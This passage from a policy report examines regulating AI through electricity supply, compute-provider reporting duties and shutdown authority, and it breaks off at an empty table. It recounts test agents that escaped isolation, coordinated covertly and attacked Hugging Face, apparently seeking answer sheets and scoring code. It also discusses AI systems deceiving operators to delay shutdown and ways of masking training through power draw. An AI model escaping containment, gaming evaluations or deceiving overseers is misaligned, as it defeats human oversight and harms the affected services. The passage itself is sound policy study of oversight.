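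Other governments have acted for similar reasons. Israel's electricity regulator stopped processing larger data center connections for 140 days from late July 2026, because requests had reached about three times the country's average consumption. In September, the board of Loudoun County in northern Virginia voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill in March 2026 that addresses AI more directly. It would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress adopted national safeguards, but Congress has not passed it.

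Supporters of regulating AI through its electricity supply value a pause because it gives officials time. But a pause doesn't affect computing already in operation, and it delays a hospital's new servers as well as a developer's next training run. Local opposition to data centers is mostly about bills, water and noise. Supporters fear that, without their involvement, this opposition will lead to blanket bans when it could lead to targeted rules for AI sites.

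### What electricity use reveals

Once a site is running, a regulator could require its operator to report new equipment, new major customers, or a switch from running models to training them. Texas is considering simpler regular checks through a draft standard contract, which would require large electricity customers to disclose their energy and water use and let ERCOT and state officials audit the figures, National Law Review reports.

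Electricity data could help test such declarations because a site's power draw limits how much computing it can do. A site that never draws more than 10 megawatts cannot be running 32,000 H100 chips at full power, since the chips alone would need about 22 megawatts. Meter readings also show when a site starts up, expands or goes idle.

Training can leave a recognizable pattern as well, because the chips work in step and draw much less power whenever they pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier, Heath and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting swings with data from real training jobs and warns that swings at certain frequencies could physically damage the grid. Demand at a site that serves a chatbot is more likely to rise and fall with its users' daily activity. The training swings take seconds or less, so an ordinary billing meter,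 which typically adds up consumption over 15 minutes, would miss most of the pattern, and a regulator would need faster recorders.

Even with those recorders, the pattern may soon fade. Choukse and colleagues tested ways to smooth the swings, such as giving the chips extra work during pauses or storing energy in batteries. According to theCUBE Research, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is drafting a category for large computing sites that would limit how quickly their demand may change. A site that followed these rules would be safer for the grid, but its electricity use would reveal less about whether it was training a model.

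Operators can also deliberately change their power demand. The software company Emerald AI says that in a Phoenix trial it cut a cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours while still providing the service promised to customers. A developer could use similar software to conceal its activity. Recent training methods also make training harder to distinguish from inference by its power use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, so much of the work is inference.

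Sensors closer to the chips could detect more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring devices attached to AI hardware among six approaches that governments might combine, but cautions that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The devices also lack the main convenience of electricity data, which is that the utility already has a meter and nobody has to enter the building.

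Electricity data, like a cloud provider's billing records, contains no information about a model's training data or safety tests, so it is most useful as a reason to ask questions. If an operator declares that its site only serves chatbot users, but 60 megawatts of demand repeatedly disappears and returns within a second, a regulator has grounds to inspect the site.

### Curtailment under Texas Senate Bill 6

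Curtailment is the last proposed lever, and the precedent supporters cite most readily is from Texas. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) directs state regulators to write connection standards for new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, and lets them lower that threshold if the law's purposes require it. The law also contains several powers to reduce demand, which differ in whom they cover and whether a data center can comply by starting its own generators.

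| Power | Sites covered | Trigger | Do backup generators count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency instruction | Above 75 MW, with backup that can supply at least half the site's demand but cannot export to the grid | An energy emergency in which ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | Yes. The customer may run them or cut demand |
| Ordered outage, or "firm load shed" | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | ERCOT must disconnect customers to keep the grid from failing | The law does not say. It requires only that the utility be able to curtail the load |
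| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Yes, according to Utility Dive |

The part of the law on ordered outages sets no minimum size, although many summaries apply the 75-megawatt threshold to it. Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* also interprets that part as covering all non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025.

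The utility must have a curtailment procedure and any necessary equipment ready before it connects these customers. This is the closest existing parallel to the shutdown hardware that supporters want at AI sites. Installing a remotely controlled breaker during construction is much cheaper than adding one to a running data center. The procedure would also specify in advance whom to call and what else would lose power.

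The provisions in the table apply only during a shortage of electricity, so none would apply if an AI agent attacked hospitals on a mild April day when Texas had power to spare. The breaker would still work, but an official would need some other legal authority to order its use, and whether that authority exists would depend on the law of emergency powers.

The Texas rules aim to free up grid power for other customers, not to stop computers. When a 100-megawatt site switches to its generators, the grid gains 100 megawatts, and the AI system may be unaffected. In a stricter decision in July 2026, Texas regulators required a site of about 525 megawatts, paired with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm, to be able to cut all its demand within 30 minutes without compensation, theCUBE Research reports. A site with its own generation must therefore still follow the grid operator's instructions as long as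 it stays connected.

### How large a training run looks to the grid

The threshold matters because a large training run can be smaller, in megawatts, than many people expect. The earlier example assumed a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips, which takes about 69 million chip-hours. Suppose, again for illustration, that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. Over 90 days:

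*32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts*

Finishing the same run in 30 days would take three times as many chips and about 135 megawatts. It would use the same total electricity, about 97 gigawatt-hours. On these assumptions, a developer can keep a dedicated site below 75 megawatts by spreading the run over more than about 54 days.

The table compares several uses of H100 chips with the thresholds in the Texas connection standards, PJM's proposal and Hydro-Québec's proposed data center rate. It assumes nothing else is running at the site.

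| Illustrative use | Power at each site | Texas, above 75 MW | PJM, 50 MW or more | Québec, above 5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, 30 days | 135 MW | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training run, 90 days | 45 MW | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The 90-day run, split among three sites | 15 MW | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A finished model on 48 chips | 0.07 MW | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

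The thresholds would cover more runs than the table suggests because they apply to the whole site. A 45-megawatt run inside a 200-megawatt campus would come under the Texas rules if the campus had a new connection. The largest AI sites are more than ten times the Texas threshold. The rules would therefore reach today's leading developers, who have no particular reason to stay small, more easily than they would reach someone trying to avoid them.

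As chips become more efficient, larger training runs will also fit under any threshold fixed in megawatts. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts. With the same 40 percent rate of use, and 15 percent added for cooling and other losses, the 90-day run would need only about 27 megawatts. A regulator could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover a larger number of ordinary data centers.

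Running a finished model is harder to regulate through electricity supply than training one. Forty-eight chips would use about 67 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars. Only a limit like Hydro-Québec's 50 kilowatts for blockchain computing would cover them, and a limit that low for AI would also cover universities, small companies and probably some hobbyists.

### Electricity and chips compared

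Most proposals to control AI through its physical inputs have focused on chips. Electricity is a weaker point of control than chips in some respects and stronger in others.

| | Advanced AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few designers, led by Nvidia, and even fewer factories | Thousands of power plants and utilities |
| Substitutes | Older or less capable chips | Gas turbines, engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries |
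| Ease of moving | Small enough to smuggle | A large site cannot move, but a developer can build or rent elsewhere |
| Control after delivery | Little, because a chip works for years without its seller's help | Continuous, as long as the site depends on the grid |
| What the supplier learns | How many chips it sold, and to whom | How much power the site uses, and when |

Supporters of the electricity proposal can point out that electricity is now harder to get than chips. CSIS considers it the tightest limit on US computing and reports that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already have. This scarcity gives electricity suppliers bargaining power over anyone who needs electricity soon, but there are far too many suppliers for a government to reach the whole industry through them.

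At least in the United States, the regulators are less scattered than the suppliers. CSIS expects nine states to host 70 percent of the country's data center capacity by 2030, including 34 percent in Virginia and Texas. New rules in those two states could cover about a third of US capacity, although they would also encourage developers to build in other states.

A developer with enough money can buy a power plant, but only a handful of companies can make leading AI chips. TheCUBE Research cites an estimate that on-site gas power costs 17 to 24 percent more than grid power in its fifth year. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that energy makes up about 7 percent of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center. These figures imply that leaving the grid would add less than 2 percent to the total annual cost. Equipment shortages are a larger obstacle, since manufacturers of big gas turbines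 already have years of orders to fill.

Regulating chips is the better way to control who may acquire advanced computing, but regulating electricity gives more control once the chips are installed, because the site needs power continuously. This is the best reason to regulate both, though electricity loses most of its advantage when a site can run without the grid.

### Mandate and expertise

Grid regulators know about voltage, reliability and prices. They have no particular ability to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, and often no legal power to act on such a judgment. Under Senate Bill 6, Texas regulators are to set standards that support business, limit wasted investment in power lines and keep the grid reliable. Refusing to connect a site because of its tenant's safety tests would be hard to justify on those grounds, and the developer would very likely sue.

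A government cannot always solve this by instructing the regulator. In early 2026 the Québec government issued two decrees supporting Hydro-Québec's higher rates. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026), a judge struck down the decrees in October, ruling that the government may express concerns to the energy regulator but cannot impose an outcome. Legislators who wanted AI safety conditions on electricity supply would probably have to write them into the regulator's governing law.

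Supporters argue that grid authorities would not have to judge AI, because a separate authority for AI safety or cybersecurity would examine the site and issue a certificate. The utility would check only that the site had one. In many places, utilities already follow a similar process for construction. They will not supply power to a new building until an inspector has approved the wiring, and they do not repeat the inspection. An AI certificate could confirm who owned the site, what kinds of work it would do, whether its shutdown procedure functioned, and which hospitals or banks relied on the same machines.

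This answers the objection about expertise, but it depends on an authority that the United States does not have. If Congress created one, that authority could regulate developers without involving the utility. The electricity rule would mainly give developers a strong reason to cooperate, since expensive chips earn nothing without power.

The comparison with wiring is also imperfect because wiring stays much the same for decades, while a data center can replace one model with another overnight. The authority would therefore have to renew its certificates regularly, and withdrawing one from a running site would be much harder than refusing a new connection.

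Officials could also abuse the certificates, for example to favor domestic companies or to find out who uses a particular AI service. Supporters propose published criteria, confidential reporting and independent review as safeguards. They would begin with a map of the largest AI sites, a much smaller step than a power to disconnect them. The map would record who controls each site, what backup power it has and how to shut it down. In its audit, ERCOT has already asked hundreds of projects about their owners and sources of power, but not about the AI systems they will run.

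## Whether policing by banks and web hosts is a model for compute providers

The customer checks proposed for cloud companies and the declarations proposed for large power connections both rely on private companies to report what they notice to officials. American banks have done this for more than 50 years, and web hosts for almost 30. Banks have helped investigators who already have a suspect, but there is little evidence that their reports have reduced money laundering. Web hosts take down a lot of illegal material, but also some that is legal.

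### What banks report, and what officials do with it

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made US banks keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress later added identity checks and reports on suspicious customers. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Businesses filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

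*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, studied more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 2017 and found that about 4 percent led to any follow-up by law enforcement. That figure may be too low, since an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank.

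The reports look more valuable from the investigators' side. According to FinCEN, 11.7 percent of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing, and in 88.6 percent the main suspect had at least one on record. The larger figure is easy to misread because anyone who regularly deposits a lot of cash will have filings. But Judge and Kashyap write that 72 percent of the staff GAO surveyed at six federal agencies said they had used the reports to help with existing cases.

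Banks do better when somebody tells them whom or what to look for. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN asked financial institutions to search their records for 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. In a separate program for tracing stolen money, victims reported losses of $362.6 million, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that amount.

It is much harder to say how much crime the system prevents. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) puts its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures of about $3 billion intercepted out of an estimated $3 trillion a year. Judge and Kashyap cite estimates of 0.2 percent from the United Nations and 1.1 percent from Europol, the EU's police agency. All of these depend on a guess at the total, and *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (Levi,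 Reuter and Halliday, 2018) concludes that no credible estimate of it exists. A low capture rate also does not prove failure, because a system that deterred criminals from using banks would seize very little.

The costs are also uncertain, but clearly large. Judge and Kashyap cite an industry survey that put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, of which Egan and Heim attribute $40.7 billion to the United States. At 11 institutions that GAO examined, identity checks accounted for 29 percent of compliance spending and reporting for 28 percent, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says that FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours per report, while the Bank Policy Institute estimates 21.41. Filing 4.8 million reports would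 take about 5,000 full-time staff by FinCEN's estimate and about 50,000 by the institute's.

### Why more reports may not help

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared report numbers in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. Reports per head rose by almost 240 percent on average. At first, reports and convictions seemed to be linked, although twice as many reports went with less than twice as many convictions. The link disappeared when the researchers compared each country with its own past and allowed for the general rise over time. The set of countries is small, and convictions for money laundering leave out drug dealers or fraudsters whom the reports helped to catch. The result still casts doubt on treating the number of reports as a sign of success.

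One explanation is that banks report too much. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how heavy fines for missed cases can push banks to report customers who are barely suspicious, which buries the useful reports. In a simplified version, a bank files a report whenever

*p > c ÷ F*

where *p* is the chance that the customer is laundering money, *c* is the cost of a report, and *F* is the fine for missing a real case. If a report costs $1,000 and the fine is $1 million, the bank will report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of guilt. At that margin, 999 of every 1,000 reports concern innocent customers.

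The same reasoning applies to the proposal to make cloud companies pay for harm. Suppose reporting a customer would shield a provider from the $9.5 billion liability in the earlier example. Even if each report cost $10,000, the provider would gain by reporting any customer with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm. A regulator that wants useful reports has to penalize worthless ones as well, or at least tell providers which ones it used.

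Penalties that are too small or too late cause the opposite problem. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over a decade, while its compliance program remained adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks more by results. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that Treasury officials complained that the existing rules too often measure success by the volume of policies and reports.

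*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder, but some evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Nazzari and Reuter consider any verdict tentative because the data are so poor, according to the Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Research Proceedings on the 6th Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025). These findings support having compute providers keep records that investigators can search, but give much less support to expecting providers to discover dangerous projects on their own.

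### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank that cannot tell which of its risky customers are criminals can drop them all, a practice called de-risking. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because such customers drew extra scrutiny. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banking. Only about 6 percent had lost an account. Delayed transfers were much more common, and they can do real damage to a charity trying to deliver food.

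Officials can also encourage banks to drop lawful customers without ordering them to. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that handled money for fraudulent merchants. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas. In the first settlement, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants, including online payday lenders.

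Trouble arose because another agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had published a list of merchant types associated with high risk. The list put Ponzi schemes, which are illegal, alongside legal businesses such as coin dealers, dating services and ammunition sellers. Payday lenders and gun dealers said banks were closing their accounts under government pressure. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014.

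Investigators did not confirm the worst accusations. The Justice Department's ethics office cleared its lawyers of misconduct in 2015. The FDIC's inspector general called the agency's part in the operation inconsequential, but found that the list had led some bank executives to think the FDIC disapproved of the businesses on it. Nobody established how many lawful businesses lost accounts due to the operation. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation had ended, and in 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders without paying damages. President Trump cited the operation in an August 2025 order telling regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to discourage banks from serving customers.

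A similar list for AI would be easy to write and would probably have similar effects. If officials described "automated vulnerability discovery" as high-risk, a cautious cloud company might drop security firms that use AI to find flaws in hospital software, since it would lose little revenue and avoid questions from its regulator. The FDIC responded to the problem by requiring its staff to put any recommendation to close an account in writing, with reasons. An AI regulator could adopt that rule from the start.

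### Wrongful removal by web hosts

Web hosts mostly act on complaints, and the safe harbors described earlier make removal the less risky choice. Several researchers have sent hosts false complaints about lawful material to see whether they would remove it.

In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright 1871 text by Multatuli with ten internet providers. It then used a free email account to complain in the name of an invented copyright society, and seven of the ten removed the text. Ahlert, Marsden and Yung tried the same thing that year with part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it quickly, but an American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including one made under penalty of perjury. In India, Dara sent flawed notices to seven companies in 2011, and six removed more than they had to.

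These small experiments tested how hosts respond to bad complaints, but did not measure how common such complaints are. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined by hand a random sample from more than 108 million real copyright removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. Nearly 30 percent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about 4 percent, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. The study did not measure how many of the doubtful requests Google granted.

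YouTube's automatic copyright system gives a rough idea of errors at the other end. It made about 722 million claims against videos in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them and won about 60 percent of those disputes, which amounts to some 2.2 million mistaken claims, or 0.3 percent of the total. The true number is presumably higher, because many people do not bother to object.

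British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites also offer some evidence on whether cutting off access works (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020). Blocking the Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, since people found other ways to get pirated material, but blocking 19 sites in 2013 raised the affected users' visits to paid streaming sites by about 12 percent. Like blocking a single site, expelling an AI customer from a single cloud may achieve little.

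### How a compute provider compares

The table compares five kinds of intermediary in their usual circumstances. "Compute provider" here means a company that rents out machines but does not operate the customer's model.

| Intermediary | Does it learn what the customer does? | Can it stop one customer without harming others? | What does a mistake cost? | Can the customer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
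| Bank | Sees each payment, but often not the reason for it | Usually, by freezing the account | The customer may be unable to pay staff or suppliers | Often, though other banks may see the same risk |
| Web host | Can inspect public pages; may not know whether they are lawful | Often, by removing one file or site | Lawful speech or trade disappears, usually until someone restores it | Usually, within days or weeks |
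| Telephone company | Knows numbers and times; does not normally listen | Yes, by disconnecting one line | Missed calls, possibly including emergency calls | Usually, now that several companies compete |
| Power company | Knows only how much power the site draws | Only if the customer has the site to itself | Idle machines, lost data, or danger to people who rely on the site | Rarely, except by moving or generating power |
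| Compute provider | Knows hours, hardware and traffic patterns; does not normally read code | Yes, but the customer's own users lose service | A lost training run, or an outage for thousands of users | Easily for a few dozen chips; hardly at all for a frontier training run |

Banks are a good model for identity checks and records. Their customers began splitting deposits to stay below $10,000, much as a developer might split a training run among three cloud providers. Congress made splitting deposits this way, known as structuring, a crime. Banks may also share information with each other about suspected laundering, under a legal shield that compute providers lack. More than 7,200 institutions have registered with FinCEN to do this, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing. Permission to share information may therefore do little on its own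 to expose a split training run.

The comparison with banks is weaker on detection. A bank sees the transfers a launderer has to make, while a compute provider mostly sees that its chips are busy. Banks can also learn from decades of convicted launderers, but providers have hardly any confirmed cases of dangerous training to study. A US bank normally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it. The same deadline might be soon enough for a compute provider to report a 90-day training run, but an AI agent could attack hundreds of networks in that time.

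For an attack in progress, the web host is the better model. A hospital can tell a cloud company which internet addresses the attack is coming from, and the company can look up the account without understanding the AI model involved. But a host that receives a complaint about a web page can look at the page, whereas a compute provider may have to trust the hospital. A competitor could abuse this by sending false complaints, as the Dutch experiment suggests. Restoring a deleted page is also easier than repairing the damage from a day's outage at an AI company.

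The rules for telephone companies offer a partial answer to the problem of resale. When US officials trace an illegal automated call, each company must say within 24 hours who passed the call to it, until the trail reaches the caller. A similar duty could help officials trace rented chips through a chain of middlemen. Tracing has not stopped illegal calls, which are still very common. Power companies resemble compute providers mainly in that both can cut off a customer.

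### What makes frontier customers easier to check

Egan and Heim's scheme could cost far less than the banking rules because it has so few customers to check. If 50 customers crossed a frontier threshold in a year and providers spent 1,000 hours investigating each one, the total would be 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff. At $100 an hour, each investigation would cost $100,000. No bank could afford that for every depositor, but it is less than 0.1 percent of the $140 million bill for the training run in the earlier example.

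A customer with a large contract also has to specify how the chips should be connected. Egan and Heim suggest this detail could help providers distinguish training from other work without looking at the customer's data. An impostor would have to keep a fake company convincing through months of meetings, which is harder than opening a bank account with a forged passport.

A compute provider with a few very large customers has more to lose by reporting one than a bank does. Losing a single depositor barely affects a bank, while a cloud company that expels a leading AI developer may lose billions in revenue and be left with a half-empty data center. Some providers also own shares in the developers they host. TD Bank neglected its anti-money-laundering duties for years, even though it had much weaker reasons to protect any particular customer. Checks on frontier AI developers may therefore need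 fewer investigators than checks on bank customers, but the investigators may need to be more independent.

These advantages depend on keeping the threshold high. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an adjusted limit would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports each year since 2014. A fixed computing threshold could also become too low as chips get cheaper. More ordinary companies would cross it, and the 50 customers might become 5,000.

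### How to test it

Comparisons with banks and web hosts are limited evidence, because a cloud company could be better or worse than either at policing its customers. A trial could measure this directly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a similar test on firms that set up shell companies, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as clients who wanted anonymous companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any.

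A regulator could hire testers to rent computing under false pretenses, with the consent of the providers' senior managers but without telling the staff who do the checks. Some testers would hide their owners, some would split a job among several providers or sublet from a middleman, and others would claim to be running a finished model while training a new one. To save money, providers could apply the checks to much smaller rentals during the trial. Renting 64 chips for a week at two dollars per chip-hour costs about $21,500, so 30 tests would cost around $650,000 in computing. The results might understate how carefully a provider examines a $140 million customer.

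The regulator would record how many testers the providers caught and how long that took. It would also have to count the honest customers whom providers wrongly reported, delayed or refused, since a provider could catch every tester by refusing everyone. Thirty tests would give only a rough estimate. If providers caught 24 of the 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 61 to 92 percent. If they wrongly flagged none of 50 honest customers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

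Even a high detection rate would be of little use if nobody acted on the reports. The trial should therefore record whether the official who receives each report opens it, asks a question or stops a job. The US government has never properly tracked money laundering reports this way. GAO found that agencies did not collect the information needed to judge their joint efforts against illicit finance, according to The Regulatory Review. In a scheme with 50 customers, the regulator could collect such information fairly easily if it started with the first report.

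## Who could lawfully order a shutdown

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop a dangerous AI system by cutting off its electricity. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic alternative would be to go to court.

### Six steps, with electricity last

Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, roughly in order of how much else they disrupt.

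| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Take it off the network and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
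| 4. Shut down the site | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable, or has been hacked |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operator | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. Its usefulness is also limited, because a cooperative data center operator can switch off the machines and their backup supply without the utility, and one who refuses may be able to keep running on generators.

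The earlier steps can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system has used the developer's monitoring and passwords against the developer, or because nobody can agree in time that there is an emergency. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. This weakens the argument that software controls and power cuts would fail independently, since the same deception could delay both.

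They do not think the legal details would matter much in a civilizational emergency, because officials might ignore them. A power cut also would not help against a system that can copy itself to other machines faster than anyone can issue an order. The law matters most when a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that officials can identify.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far, and it never got past the first few steps. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on its models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through a message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose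 AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reported that the agents were after the test's answer sheets. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they seemed more interested in how the scoring software worked.

The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and moved to contain them that day.

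OpenAI ran both the models and the test, so it could contain the agents without help from a utility. The failure was in detection. A government with the power to shut down any data center in the country could not have used that power against the agents before July 20 unless it had identified them sooner than OpenAI did.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that a new shutdown power is needed, although it prompted Congress to propose one. A better test would be a case where the developer disputed the accusation or had no control over the machines.

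### What US officials could order today

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that no single federal law governs AI in the United States. Officials would therefore have to use powers that Congress created for other emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a compromised system, but this power does not extend to private companies.

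Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden shortage. The secretary does not have to hold a hearing, so an order can go out the same day. This power was the basis for the emergency instructions to data centers during Winter Storm Fern. The section's list of emergencies ends with "other causes," which might include an AI attack. The larger difficulty is that the section authorizes officials to get electricity to people who need it. A lawyer would have to argue that the power to order delivery includes the power to forbid it, even when the grid has electricity to spare.

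Section 215A of the same act is more promising, though narrower. It applies when a malicious act carried out electronically threatens the computers that keep the grid reliable. Once the president declares the emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever measures are necessary to protect the grid, again without a hearing. The orders can bind any owner, operator or user of critical electrical infrastructure, and last for up to 15 days unless renewed. The section might apply in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical because the agent has broken into utilities as well as hospitals. It would not apply if the agent had attacked only hospitals. Lawyers could still argue about whether an AI agent can act maliciously and whether a data center counts as a "user."

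The Defense Production Act covers a wider range of emergencies, because its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The president can make companies give priority to government orders and can allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could claim the chips running a dangerous system and displace the customer. Congress did not design the act for this, and a court might well reject it. The act also protects companies from damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Any shutdown law could include the same protection, which would give utilities and cloud companies much less reason to fear lawsuits over wrongful disconnection.

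Other powers depend on a foreign connection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An order can take effect immediately and bind any American company, including a cloud provider. But the president could not easily use the act to shut down an AI agent that an American firm runs in the United States. The act also exempts informational materials, and in September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok hours before they were due to take effect.

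The US government has used only one of these powers, export controls, to take a leading AI model away from its users. It did so through its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. In the House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah describes the order as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to the company's Fable 5 model. The directive is good evidence that an order to a cooperative developer can work, but much weaker evidence that the government could stop an AI system from running altogether, since export law is about who receives a technology.

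For the network connections in step five, the Communications Act lets the president close wired communications facilities, but only during a war or threat of war. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for this step as ill-suited, untested, or both.

State utility commissions oversee retail electricity service and can issue emergency orders, but their job is to keep service safe, reliable and affordable. The curtailment rules in Texas Senate Bill 6 likewise apply only when electricity is short. Governors may have broader powers. Texas law counts a "cybersecurity event" as a possible disaster and lets the governor commandeer private property to respond to one, subject to compensation. The governor might be able to use this power to take over a data center and switch it off, though that would be a novel use of the law. Louisiana's governor declared an emergency over ransomware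 in 2019, but did so to get help to school districts.

A president could also order a shutdown without clear authority and leave the courts to decide later whether it was lawful. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. If an AI system had been off for that long, the emergency would presumably be over. But a utility that received such an order would have to decide within hours whether to obey it, and some would consult their lawyers before deciding.

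### The route through the courts

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. The hospital could ask for one itself, because the main federal law against hacking lets victims seek injunctions.

Judges have already used such orders against criminals' computers in other companies' buildings. In February 2011 Microsoft sued the operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. In mid-March, with court approval, Microsoft and US marshals seized equipment from five hosting companies in seven American cities. They did not yet know who the operators were, and they acted everywhere at once so that the operators could not move the network. Officials could seize the computers running an AI agent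 in much the same way. But Microsoft had spent months mapping Rustock, and the court case alone took about five weeks. An AI agent that was adapting to efforts to stop it would be unlikely to stay on the same computers that long.

An injunction normally binds the people sued and those actively working with them. A colocation operator that knows nothing about its tenant's agent may not be bound, so the hospital or the government would be wise to name the operator in the lawsuit. A judge can also use the All Writs Act of 1789 to make an outsider help carry out an order. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made New York Telephone help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court gave weight to the company's status as a highly regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. A power company's similar duty normally discourages it from cutting off customers, but it could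 become a reason to make the company help with a shutdown.

The table applies these powers to Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical, assuming that the deploying firm is American and the colocation site is in Texas. The times are rough estimates of how long it would take to issue an order once officials know where the machines are.

| Power | Would it apply? | Who would receive the order | Time to issue |
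|---|---|---|---|
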